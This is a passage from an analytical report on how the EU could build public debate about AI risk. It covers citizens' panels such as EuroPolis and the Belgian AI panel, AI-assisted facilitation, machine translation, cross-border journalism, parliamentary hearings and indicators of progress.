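The best evidence on discussion across languages comes from EuroPolis, a deliberative poll held just before the 2009 European elections. A deliberative poll surveys a random sample of people, brings them together to discuss an issue, and surveys them again. Researchers invited 600 people from across the EU to Brussels (Sanders 2012, *The Effects of Deliberative Polling in an EU-wide Experiment*). The 348 who came spent three days discussing immigration and climate change in 25 small groups and in plenary sessions with experts and politicians. A control group of 729 people stayed at home and answered the same questions in April and August.

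| Measure, on a scale from 0 to 10 | Participants, April to August | Control group, April to August |
|---|---|---|
| Favourable to immigration | 5.47 to 5.79 | 5.08 to 5.10 |
| Climate action before economic growth | 5.87 to 6.32 | 5.56 to 5.80 |
| Seriousness of climate change | 7.53 to 8.26 | 7.49 to 7.62 |
| Sense of being European | 7.11 to 7.53 | 6.76 to 6.83 |

Participants changed slightly more than the control group on every measure in the table. After Sanders adjusted for age, education, politics and other characteristics, taking part raised scores on immigration and climate action by just under 0.4 points each.

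The timing of the change makes it harder to attribute to the discussions. Researchers also surveyed participants when they arrived in Brussels and when they left. Support for climate action had risen from 5.87 to 6.29 by the time they arrived, reached 6.65 by the end of the event and fell back to 6.32 by August. Nearly all the lasting change had therefore appeared before the participants met. By then they had received briefing materials and knew they would have to discuss the subject, which may have been enough to make them think about it. Sanders tested five explanations for the changes in opinion, including greater knowledge, better discussions and pressure to conform, and found none satisfactory.

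EuroPolis shows that Europeans can hold an organised discussion through interpreters. Fiket, Olsen and Trenz, in *Deliberation under conditions of language pluralism*, call it an ideal case for testing whether deliberation works across political cultures. The project concluded, in CORDIS's *Final Report Summary*, that there are "no principled hurdles" to deliberative democracy in the EU. But the control group had no discussion, so comparing it with the participants cannot show what effect interpretation had. Measuring that effect would require assigning some people at random to groups that share a language. The EuroPolis researchers could also afford to assess the quality of discussion in only seven of the 25 groups, and those seven used a limited set of languages.

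Deliberation also doesn't always make people more supportive of the EU's plans. The Open Society Foundations report that in an earlier EU-wide poll, held in 22 languages, participants from older and newer member states tended to converge, but opinion shifted against admitting more countries, particularly Ukraine and Turkey.

### The Conference on the Future of Europe and virtual worlds

The EU institutions first used citizens' panels on a large scale in the Conference on the Future of Europe, held in 2021 and 2022. About 800 citizens took part in four European panels, and more than 50,000 people were active on a multilingual website. The conference produced 49 proposals containing 326 measures. According to *AI & Democracy* (Nahr, Schäfer and colleagues, 2025), the Council judged that the EU could carry out 95% of the measures without changing its treaties, and many were already in force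 or in preparation. *AI & Democracy* comes from two organisations that run such exercises, and the figures don't show how many of the measures the institutions would have adopted anyway.

The Commission's panels grew out of the conference. One, in spring 2023, covered virtual worlds, the computer-generated environments that companies were then promoting as the "metaverse". Its 150 members held their second session inside a virtual world built for the purpose and had made 23 recommendations by the end of the panel.

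Petit and Oleart observed all three sessions and criticised the panel in *Citizenwashing EU Tech Policy* (2026). The Commission had asked what should guide the development of "desirable and fair virtual worlds", which left no room to ask whether Europe should develop them at all. The organisers showed a promotional video by the carmaker Renault without presenting a critical view. An improvised comedy act answered members' questions alongside the experts. In the last working session, a member was still asking what the metaverse was. Only one recommendation mentioned binding legislation. When the Commission published its strategy that July, it acknowledged the panel but mostly cited the recommendations where they supported its own arguments.

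No later Commission panel has come closer to AI risk. Other panels have covered food waste, study abroad, energy efficiency, hatred in society, the budget, fairness between generations, crisis preparedness and democratic resilience. The panel on democratic resilience, which ended on 22 November 2026, discussed AI as one topic among many. Its members gave their 23 recommendations to Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner who also oversees enforcement of the AI Act, as The Brussels Times' *EU citizens demand tougher safeguards for democracy* (2026) reports. By early December there was no public sign that the Commission was planning a panel on AI itself.

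### Sixty Belgians on AI

Belgium held a national panel on AI while it chaired the Council of the European Union in 2024. According to the presidency's report, *A Citizens' View of Artificial Intelligence within the EU* (2024), the organisers posted 16,200 invitations, and 1,170 people, or 7%, signed up. From these they drew 60 members to match the population by region, language, sex and education, with extra places for young people. Each member received €320, and the organisers paid for childcare and hotels. All 60 turned up, and only three dropped out. Although such a draw can give each region its share of seats, it doesn't show what the 93% who didn't sign up would have said.

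The members spoke Dutch or French and met for three weekends between February and April. They tried out 15 AI applications, questioned experts and agreed on nine messages. They wanted people to make the final decisions in medicine and war, and they called for a large public effort to explain AI. They also preferred several competing European AI companies to a single champion, and suggested a tax on profits from AI. They disagreed most sharply with EU policy on deepfakes, which they wanted the AI Act to treat as high-risk. None of the nine messages was specifically about frontier models or catastrophic risk.

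The panel came too late to change the AI Act, which the European Parliament approved between the panel's first and second weekends. The organisers hoped it would inspire the EU's strategic agenda for 2024 to 2029, but they also described its views as "a message to society, not just political players", so no institution had to make a particular decision in response. The Act still requires only labels for most deepfakes. The panel also mentioned fake nude images, but the 2026 ban on AI that makes them followed the Grok scandal.

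Petit and Oleart also attended this panel and accuse both panels of "citizenwashing", or creating a false impression of public support for policies that suit large technology companies. Their evidence on procedure is strong. The more than 40 experts came mostly from research, consulting and business, while trade unions and critical digital rights groups were missing. Organisers told Petit and Oleart that they had changed the line-up for the last weekend because panel members had been too critical of AI earlier.

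The accusation fits the Belgian panel's conclusions less well. Petit and Oleart write that private investment and low taxes dominated its economic ideas, with little attention to the environment. Yet the members devoted one of their nine messages to AI's ecological footprint, called monopolies a danger to democracy and raised the possibility of a universal basic income. Companies are unlikely to have written that list. A badly balanced panel can still produce independent ideas, though the Belgian members might have gone further if they had heard from a trade union.

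The choice of experts may also have contributed to the change in members' opinions. On a scale from 1 to 5, their average trust in AI rose from 2.6 to 3.8 during the panel, and their average agreement that AI threatened employment fell from 2.9 to 1.5. Without a control group or a more critical set of experts, it is impossible to tell how much of this change came from better information and how much from the choice of experts.

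### AI as facilitator and note-taker

Panels need many interpreters, facilitators and note-takers, so organisers hope AI can do some of the work. In Belgium, they used software to transcribe several discussions and had GPT-4 summarise them. Some recordings from laptop microphones were too poor to transcribe, but those from individual microphones worked well. The summaries largely agreed with the facilitators' notes, though details were missing in a few cases. Petit and Oleart call the transcription test unsuccessful, while the organisers call the technology "highly effective".

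Today's models are much better than GPT-4, but checking their summaries remains difficult. Reber (2025), in *New Conditions for Philosophers to Catch the Wave of Citizen Deliberation*, observes that we know much better how to evaluate a translation than a summary meant to reflect every opinion in a political debate. A summary can be accurate in every sentence and still omit the one Latvian who disagreed. Comparing it with a facilitator's notes won't reveal the omission if the facilitator left her out too. The safest check is probably to ask the panel members whether they recognise their arguments in the summary.

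People may also be less willing to join a panel that uses AI. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation*, tested this with 1,850 people in Germany. Each respondent read descriptions of six tasks, such as summarising contributions or checking facts, with three randomly assigned to AI and three to people. When AI did the task, willingness to take part was 0.30 points lower (about 0.15 standard deviations), against an average of 3.95, and expected quality was 0.29 points lower (about 0.22 standard deviations). Jungherr and Rauchfleisch call this an "AI penalty", though it is fairly small. Respondents were particularly sceptical about AI that summarises or organises arguments, but rated AI and people about equally for fact-checking.

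Tessler and colleagues (2024) found a more positive response among people who used such a system. A language model drafted statements meant to express the common ground in small British groups, and participants preferred them to statements written by human mediators. Both findings can be true, because people can dislike the idea of an AI mediator and still be satisfied after trying one. But Jungherr and Rauchfleisch point out that people have to decide whether to join before they have tried it.

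For a panel on AI risk, the penalty could bias the membership on the question under discussion. It was largest among people who saw AI as risky and small or absent among those who saw benefits. Suppose that 40% of the public is very worried about AI, and that mentioning AI facilitators in the invitation lowers their sign-up rate from 7% to 5% but leaves everyone else's at 7%. Very worried people would then make up only 32% of volunteers. Organisers could correct for this by asking volunteers about their attitude to AI before the draw, or avoid it by using human facilitators.

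### The people outside the room

Even a perfectly run panel faces Lafont's objection that the public would have to defer blindly to its members. As she puts it, "Empowering the few is hardly ever a way of empowering the many." About 1,300 people have sat on the Commission's nine panels in four years. At that rate, an adult has about a 1 in 20,000 chance of being chosen over 60 years.

Supporters of deliberative polls answer that the members stand in for everyone else, because their conclusions show what the public would think if it were better informed. That prediction is useful, but it doesn't change the minds of people outside the panel. If the Belgian government had relaxed its plans to protect workers because 60 citizens no longer feared for jobs, millions of others would have been as afraid as before and would not have heard what reassured the panel. The prediction is also imprecise.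 With 150 members, a 60% majority has a margin of error of about eight points even if the sample is perfectly random, and five or six people per country are too few to show whether Poles and Danes disagree.

Panels are easier to defend if they start a wider public debate instead of replacing it, and Lafont herself accepts them in that role. Media coverage can help start that debate, but panels may not get it. The Belgian organisers invited the press every weekend and few journalists came, which surprised the members. The Commission streams its panels' plenary sessions and runs an open online discussion alongside them, but people have to know about a panel to look for these. Journalists might take more interest if a panel were about to influence a disputed decision.

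Parliaments can provide that connection. In Belgium, citizens can propose a debate in parliament between its members and people chosen by lot, according to Belgium's foreign ministry (FPS Foreign Affairs). A politician who rejects a panel's recommendation in such a debate has to explain why in front of the people who wrote it, and opponents can take up the recommendation in the next election.

A referendum reaches the most people because every voter can decide on a citizens' assembly's recommendations. Irish voters approved same-sex marriage in 2015 and the legalisation of abortion in 2018 after citizens' assemblies had recommended both. In British Columbia, a citizens' assembly proposed a new electoral system, which failed in 2005 because it won 58% of the vote and needed 60%. However, the EU has no power to hold a binding referendum across all its members, and a vote on a technical question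 about AI could easily become a vote on national governments, as Moravcsik found with the EU constitution. A debate and vote in the European Parliament is more realistic.

### A panel on restricting frontier models

The following panel is a hypothetical example. It would answer one question: how dangerous must a frontier model be before the Commission restricts it on the EU market? Companies and the AI Office now largely settle this between them.

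| Element | Design | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 270 members: four from each country and 162 more shared out by population | Every country has several voices, and Germany has about 34 |
| Selection | By lot, matching the public in age, sex, education and worry about AI | People who distrust AI are not under-represented |
| Languages | All 24 in plenary; 27 groups of ten with at most four languages each, mixed again every weekend | Groups stay manageable, and arguments travel between countries |
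| Evidence | Experts who disagree, each with declared funding and equal time; members choose a third of them | Neither the Commission nor the industry controls the briefing |
| Result | Recommendations with the votes and the minority's reasons | The public can see what remains in dispute |
| Reply | A written answer to each recommendation within three months, in all 24 languages, then a debate in Parliament | The Commission has to defend its choice in public |

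The witnesses would include a safety researcher from a model provider, a scientist who thinks catastrophic risk is exaggerated and another who thinks companies underestimate it. Someone from a hospital that relies on a frontier model could describe what would happen to patients if the model were suddenly withdrawn, and someone who defends power grids could describe an attack. Trade unions, digital rights groups and the political groups in Parliament could each nominate a witness, which would bring in the organisations that Petit and Oleart found missing.

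The members would begin with three rival rules. Under the first, the Commission restricts a model only after it has contributed to serious harm. Under the second, the Commission acts when tests reveal a dangerous capability and the provider cannot show that its safeguards work. Under the third, it acts when independent experts put the yearly chance of an attack that kills more than 1,000 people above 1 in 10,000. The first rule keeps useful products available longest, but the Commission may act too late. The second depends on good tests, and the third on probabilities that experts may be unable to estimate. Members could change the rules, combine them or reject all three. They would also have to say who should bear the burden of proof when the experts disagree.

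The panel would recommend a standing rule for the AI Office to apply, since 270 people cannot reconvene each time a company releases a model. The panel could not bind the Commission, which has the legal responsibility, so the Commission would have to promise in advance to answer. Merely welcoming the members' contribution would not count as an answer. If the Commission chose a weaker rule than the panel recommended, it would have to say which argument it rejected and what evidence it relied on.

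Researchers could also test the panel's reasoning on people outside it by showing the panel's strongest arguments on each side to a random half of a large survey sample. If those people moved towards the panel's choice, the Commission would have some evidence that the panel's reasons could persuade the wider public. If they didn't, the Commission would know it still had to make the case to the public.

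## Translation, cross-border journalism and parliamentary debate

Nearly all of the EU's 450 million people will never sit on a citizens' panel, but they could still hear one another's arguments about AI. Software can translate a Polish article for a Portuguese reader, journalists in several countries can report a story together, and politicians can argue about AI where voters will notice. Translation is the cheapest of these and has improved the most, but it probably does the least on its own to create a shared debate.

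### What machine translation can now do

For *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025) had professional translators mark errors in machine and human translations and score each passage from 0 to 100. They chose difficult texts. The English news articles were all opinion pieces, which a cross-border debate needs most.

| Translation | Best system | Human translator | Tenth-best system |
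|---|---|---|---|
| Czech to German | 90.7 | 82.8 | 82.0 |
| English to Czech | 88.7 | 84.5 | 76.7 |
| English to Estonian | 78.8 | 83.1 | 51.7 |

Different people scored each language pair, so the figures are comparable only within a row. Eight systems beat the human translator from Czech to German. A single annotator scored all the translations in each of the first two rows, so those results are less certain. But the best system, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, equalled or beat human translation in ten language pairs overall. Google has since released stronger models.

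Estonian, a small language, still lacks a wide choice of good machine translation systems. The best system came within five points of the human translator, but the tenth-best was 27 points behind the best, compared with 12 points for Czech. An Estonian newspaper therefore has to choose its translation software much more carefully than a Czech one.

Policy texts are harder to translate in another way, because one wrong word can reverse an argument. If "the Commission may restrict the model" becomes "the Commission must restrict the model", the Commission appears to have no discretion. Kocmi and colleagues report that even the best systems struggle with specialised terms in some languages. The EU's laws already exist in 24 languages, so a publisher's translation software could take the official terms from them.

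Automatic quality checks don't reliably catch bad translations. Kanojia, Lo and colleagues (*In the Blind*, 2026) used three scoring programs to pick the best of many machine translations of 3,277 documents. In about 150 cases, the chosen translation was fluent but in the wrong language, usually Russian or Ukrainian instead of Kazakh or Belarusian. Estonian had three such cases in 198 documents. A simple language detector removed all of them, so this particular fault is easy to fix.

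Checking a machine translation costs far more than producing it. If human translators charged 10 cents a word, putting a 1,000-word article into the other 23 official EU languages would cost €2,300. Software does it for almost nothing. But if an editor spends 20 minutes checking each version, the article takes almost eight hours of skilled work, so most publishers could check only their most important pieces.

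### Why translated articles go unread

Better translation doesn't give a Portuguese reader a reason to look for a Polish article. In the European Science-Media Hub's *A scientist's opinion* (2025), the media researcher Jan Erik Kermer calls this a problem of discoverability, because good reporting from neighbouring countries exists but search engines and social media seldom show it to people. Only about one news story in ten concerns the EU, and fewer concern neighbouring countries. Around 30% of respondents to a European Parliament survey had not recently seen, read or heard any news about the EU.

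Kermer helped to write a study for the Parliament on one possible remedy, a website that would carry broadcasters' news from across the EU with automatic subtitles in every official language (Bleyer-Simon, Da Costa Leite Borges and colleagues, 2025, *A European news streaming platform*). *A multilingual news platform for better-informed EU citizens* (Garcia-Verdugo, 2025) describes how public broadcasters would join first, the EU would pay for the technology but not the programmes, and the site would recommend stories from countries whose news a viewer had never clicked on.

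Subtitling requires translating speech, and in Kocmi and colleagues' test, the top system for each language usually did worst on speech, partly because it was translating an automatic transcript that already contained mistakes. The best Estonian score was 83 for news articles and 71 for speech. Kermer says people could not check all the subtitles, and that viewers should not use the platform as their main source of news. He also concedes that earlier European media projects struggled to attract anyone outside specialist circles.

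It is probably better to put translated stories on websites people already visit. In the project A European Perspective, public broadcasters translated one another's articles with AI, and each broadcaster's editors chose which to show on its own site. EBU's *Final A European Perspective results are in* (2023) counts 20 partners in 17 countries and a "potential audience" of 245 million, though that figure doesn't measure how many people read a translated article. A Portuguese reader would at least come across the Polish argument without searching for it, if an editor in Lisbon chose to run it.

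### Shared newsrooms

Journalists who work with colleagues abroad are more likely to find such an argument. News agencies are the most promising place to start, because one agency report can appear in dozens of newspapers. The European Newsroom, which the German agency dpa coordinates in Brussels, began with 16 agencies and about €1.8 million of EU money, according to the Bulgarian agency BTA. European Newsroom's *Which agencies are participating?* now lists agencies from 24 countries, 18 of them in the EU. The nine member states without one include Finland, Hungary, Ireland and all three Baltic states. Like extra correspondents in Brussels, the newsroom may mainly strengthen vertical links.

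The newer EU-funded projects depend less on Brussels. In April 2026 the European Commission chose three joint newsrooms to share €7.4 million over two years (*Commission awards €7.4 million to media reporting on European affairs*, 2026). The Franco-German broadcaster Arte leads one of them, with partners including Italy's *Internazionale* and Poland's *Gazeta Wyborcza*. Another links newsrooms such as Hungary's *HVG* and Romania's HotNews for cross-border reporting online.

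Investigations of welfare algorithms show how this can work for AI. In 2023 the non-profit newsroom Lighthouse Reports and its partners analysed a model that Rotterdam had used to select benefit claimants for fraud checks. Lighthouse later investigated similar systems with *Le Monde* in France and *Svenska Dagbladet* in Sweden. Each newspaper could write about victims and officials from its own country, which is what national editors look for, and compare them with cases elsewhere. Frontier models are harder to investigate this way because a few American companies hold most of the evidence. Reporters could still ask all 27 EU governments the same question, such as whether they would support withdrawing a model their hospitals use, and publish the answers together.

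### Audience figures and subsidies

Publishers' audience claims make multilingual outlets look more influential than they are. Euronews has 13 language editions, and its *About us* page says that 82% of Europe's homes "access" the channel. The European Commission's *Results of the 2024 call Pan-European Audiovisual Reporting* (2024) calls the same percentage "technical reach", meaning these households can receive the channel whether or not they watch it.

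In July 2025, 15 media and technology partners launched ChatEurope, a Commission-funded chatbot that answers questions about European affairs in all EU languages, using the partners' articles. ChatEurope's *Geopolitics, Defence, and the Economy* reports just over 1,200 questions in the last quarter of 2025, or about 13 a day for the whole EU. Some 18% concerned digital policy, and the Chinese retailer Shein, not AI, drew the most attention. The service started badly, and The Decoder's *EU-funded ChatEurope news chatbot delivers outdated and incorrect answers* describes its early mistakes. Its partners have since worked on its accuracy, but even an accurate chatbot would not create a European debate if it received only 13 questions a day.

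The European Commission's *Multimedia Actions* gives a 2026 budget of €21.1 million for reporting on EU affairs, or less than five cents per resident. In 2024 Euronews won almost €8 million of this funding to make 2,000 items, about €4,000 each. The public benefit is hard to judge. When the Media and Journalism Research Center (2024) interviewed recipients of EU media grants, they described effects ranging "from high to nonexistent".

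EU funding may also compromise editorial independence. The Commission's contracts require that independence, but a newsroom that hopes for another grant may avoid offending the Commission even if no official interferes. *Brussels's Media Machine*, published by MCC Brussels, argues that much of the money goes to media whose content matches EU policy. MCC Brussels is partisan, since it belongs to a Hungarian college that Viktor Orbán's government endowed, and a match with EU policy does not prove that the grants caused it. The conflict of interest is still real, particularly for AI, because the Commission department that runs these grants also contains the AI Office. A reporter investigating the office's handling of a frontier model might depend on that department for her salary.

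Commercial income can compromise an outlet too. The Brussels Times' *Euronews accused of taking money from authoritarian regimes* summarises an investigation by Euractiv, a competitor of Euronews. Euractiv reported that Euronews had commercial deals with Azerbaijan, Kazakhstan and Uzbekistan, and that 48 employees had written a letter about the erosion of editorial independence. It also reported that Euronews had by then received more than €350 million in EU subsidies. The subsidies had kept the channel running but evidently had not protected it from other pressures.

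The EU could reduce the conflict of interest by letting a panel of editors and academics award the grants for several years at a time, without giving the Commission a vote. It could do this through AgoraEU, the culture and media programme proposed for the budget that starts in 2028. Member states had not yet settled the programme's funding in May 2026 (EBU, 2026).

### When parties disagree about Europe

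An open disagreement between politicians gives editors a reason to cover AI that no subsidy can supply. The political scientists Swen Hutter and Edgar Grande measure how politicised an issue is with an index:

politicisation = salience × (actor expansion + polarisation)

Salience is the issue's share of public debate, actor expansion is how far the argument has spread beyond government, and polarisation is how far apart the positions are. Because the index multiplies by salience, an issue that hardly anyone mentions scores close to zero even if it is highly polarised. Researchers' sharp disagreement about catastrophic risk from AI therefore adds little to the index in a country whose parties and newspapers ignore it.

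Andreas Schuck and colleagues compared media coverage during the 2009 European elections in all 27 countries then in the EU. Media reported more on Europe where national parties disagreed more about it. This supports Follesdal and Hix's view that political disagreement helps create public attention, although parties may also choose to fight over subjects that journalists already like to cover. The parties were also arguing about European integration itself, which is easier to turn into news than the conditions for releasing an AI model.

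### National parliaments before the Council decides

National parliaments offer the most direct way to connect an EU decision with domestic debate. In Denmark, which has the best-known procedure, a minister presents the government's negotiating position to the parliament's European affairs committee before important Council votes, and may proceed only if the parties against it don't hold a majority. Opposition parties can therefore demand changes before the Council votes.

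Under the EU treaties, national parliaments normally have eight weeks between receiving a draft law in their own languages and its appearance on the Council's agenda for a decision. They could use that time to debate the next amendment to the AI Act. They could also debate a new computing threshold for frontier models during the three months in which the Council can object to it. No government can block a threshold alone, so a Danish minister who wanted to object would need allies, and Danish politicians would have to find out what Finns, Italians and others thought.

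These debates would require little beyond parliamentary time. Their larger drawback is that they would reduce governments' room to bargain, since a minister who announces a minimum demand in Copenhagen reveals it to every other government. Parliaments can limit this by hearing the details of a fallback position in private and debating the main aim in public. The debates could also become a formality that a few specialists attend and nobody reports. Several parliaments could make them more newsworthy by debating the same question in the same fortnight and inviting a politician from a country that takes the opposite view.

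The route has a limit that national procedures cannot remove, because the Council votes on laws but not on whether the AI Office accepts a company's safety case. Members of national parliaments can question their ministers about that decision, but the ministers can truthfully answer that they did not make it.

### Hearings with the AI Office and model providers

Questions about how the AI Office supervises frontier models belong in the European Parliament. The president of the European Central Bank appears in public before one of Parliament's committees every quarter, although politicians may not give the bank instructions. The head of the AI Office could do the same. Members could ask what the office had learned about frontier models, which companies' criteria it had questioned and why it had closed a case. The office could keep attack methods and open investigations confidential.

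Interpretation would make such hearings unusually useful to national media, because members could speak their own languages. If a Greek member asked in Greek whether a model could disrupt the ferries, Greek television could show a domestic politician raising a local subject without having to translate the clip. The same report might also show Greek viewers a Swedish member's follow-up question.

Getting companies to attend and answer is harder. When Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook met leading members of the Parliament in 2018, they asked all their questions first, and he chose which ones to answer in the time left. A hearing on frontier models would need short questions with immediate answers and time to follow up. The Parliament also cannot force an American executive to attend. In 2024 it withdrew the access badges of Amazon's lobbyists after the company had declined invitations, but that penalty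 is little more than an inconvenience. Legislators could require providers of models with systemic risk to appear publicly every year, but that would mean amending the AI Act again.

### AI in the 2029 European elections

Elections would extend the argument to people who never watch a hearing. In the 2024 campaign, the parties mostly agreed that AI should not be used to deceive voters. By 2029 they could instead give different answers to questions that the AI Act leaves open:

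- Should a company need the AI Office's approval before it releases a frontier model?
- Should the EU ban public downloads of models above a certain level of capability?
- Should the rules cover dangerous tests inside a company's laboratory?

A party could answer no to all three and defend that as the best way to keep European companies competitive, but it matters to voters that another party answers yes. The organisers of the lead candidates' televised debate could ask each candidate the same questions, and so could the makers of voting advice applications, which compare a user's opinions with the parties' positions. The European University Institute has run one across the EU since 2009. It costs little and makes parties in different countries respond to the same statements, so a Spanish voter could see which Polish and Swedish parties agreed with her.

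Parties may choose not to debate AI. Large parties with internal divisions tend to avoid European subjects, and several of them are split over AI between supporters of industry and supporters of regulation. The abstentions on the AI Omnibus in June 2026 show that many members had reservations, but politicians also abstain to avoid taking a side. Nobody can make parties disagree sincerely about AI, and if voters care more about rents and wages, keeping quiet about it will be a sensible strategy.

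### Polarisation and alarm

Party conflict could also make the debate worse. In experiments with American voters, James Druckman, Erik Peterson and Rune Slothuus (2013) found that when people learned the parties were far apart on an issue, they followed their own party more and paid less attention to the strength of the arguments. They also became more confident in their opinions. If this happened with AI, Europeans might come to see belief in catastrophic risk as a sign of being on the left or the right, and stop asking whether the evidence supported it.

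Europe's dispute over genetically modified crops is a warning that public debate can lead to deadlock. Years of public conflict made it very hard for governments to agree on approvals, whatever the EU's scientific advisers concluded, and in 2015 the EU let each country decide whether to allow cultivation. That compromise would not work for frontier models, because attacks that use them can cross borders. Deadlock over AI would leave AI companies' own criteria in place.

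The usual reply is that debate consists of disagreement, which justifies some kinds of conflict but not all. People who want cheap medical AI soon and people who fear a large-scale cyberattack have a real conflict, and keeping it out of politics just leaves someone else to settle it. But a dispute between countries, such as "reckless France" against "timid Germany", would repeat the worst of the euro crisis.

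Alarm is a problem only when it exceeds the danger, and nobody can say with confidence how dangerous frontier models are. Politicians should therefore debate how to respond to test results and leave checking those results to people who can repeat the tests. Open evaluations would make it harder for parties to invent a catastrophe or deny a dangerous capability. With that protection, political debate about how much AI risk to accept seems worth the chance of polarisation, because companies and officials would otherwise make that decision.

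### Four indicators of progress

Any of these remedies could produce activity without debate, so measures of progress should not depend on grant recipients' own claims. Four such measures would cover most of the progress that matters here.

| Indicator | How to measure it | Starting point | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salience | Add AI to Eurobarometer's list of important issues for a random half of respondents | None; AI was not on the list in spring 2026 | People may choose AI because of jobs and know nothing of frontier models |
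| Frame overlap | Compare AI coverage in all 24 languages, and publish the lowest results as well as the median | Roughly half among four newspapers in January 2024 | Copied agency reports raise it |
| Cross-border quotation | Count speakers from other EU countries in articles on AI, and how many of them get a reply | None for AI; 17% for speakers from other European countries in older articles on all political subjects | Newspapers may quote only ministers |
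| Parliamentary debates | Count the national parliaments that debate their government's position on AI before the Council decides | None | Members may read out statements to an empty chamber |

The Eurobarometer question would give accurate results for the EU as a whole but not for single countries. Half of a typical survey's sample is about 13,000 people. If 5% of them chose AI, the margin of error would be about half a percentage point, assuming a design effect of 2. In a country with 500 respondents it would be 2.7 points, so if 5% chose AI there, the true share could easily be 3% or 7%. Combining four surveys would halve that margin.

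Comparing 24 languages produces 276 pairs, and the average overlap could be high even if Latvian or Maltese coverage had little in common with the rest. Cross-border quotation takes the most work to measure because people still have to judge whether one speaker is answering another. Coding 200 articles in each language would mean reading 4,800, which is feasible for a group of universities. They would be better placed to publish the results than the Commission, which would be evaluating its own communication.

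Researchers could take the first measurements in 2027 and repeat them before and after the 2029 elections. The pattern across the measures matters more than any single figure. If salience and frame overlap rise while cross-border quotation stays flat, Europeans will be worrying about the same dangers without hearing from one another, and funding reporting partnerships will be more useful than another information campaign. If quotation rises but salience doesn't, the exchange is probably confined to people who already follow AI, and better translation will do little to widen it.
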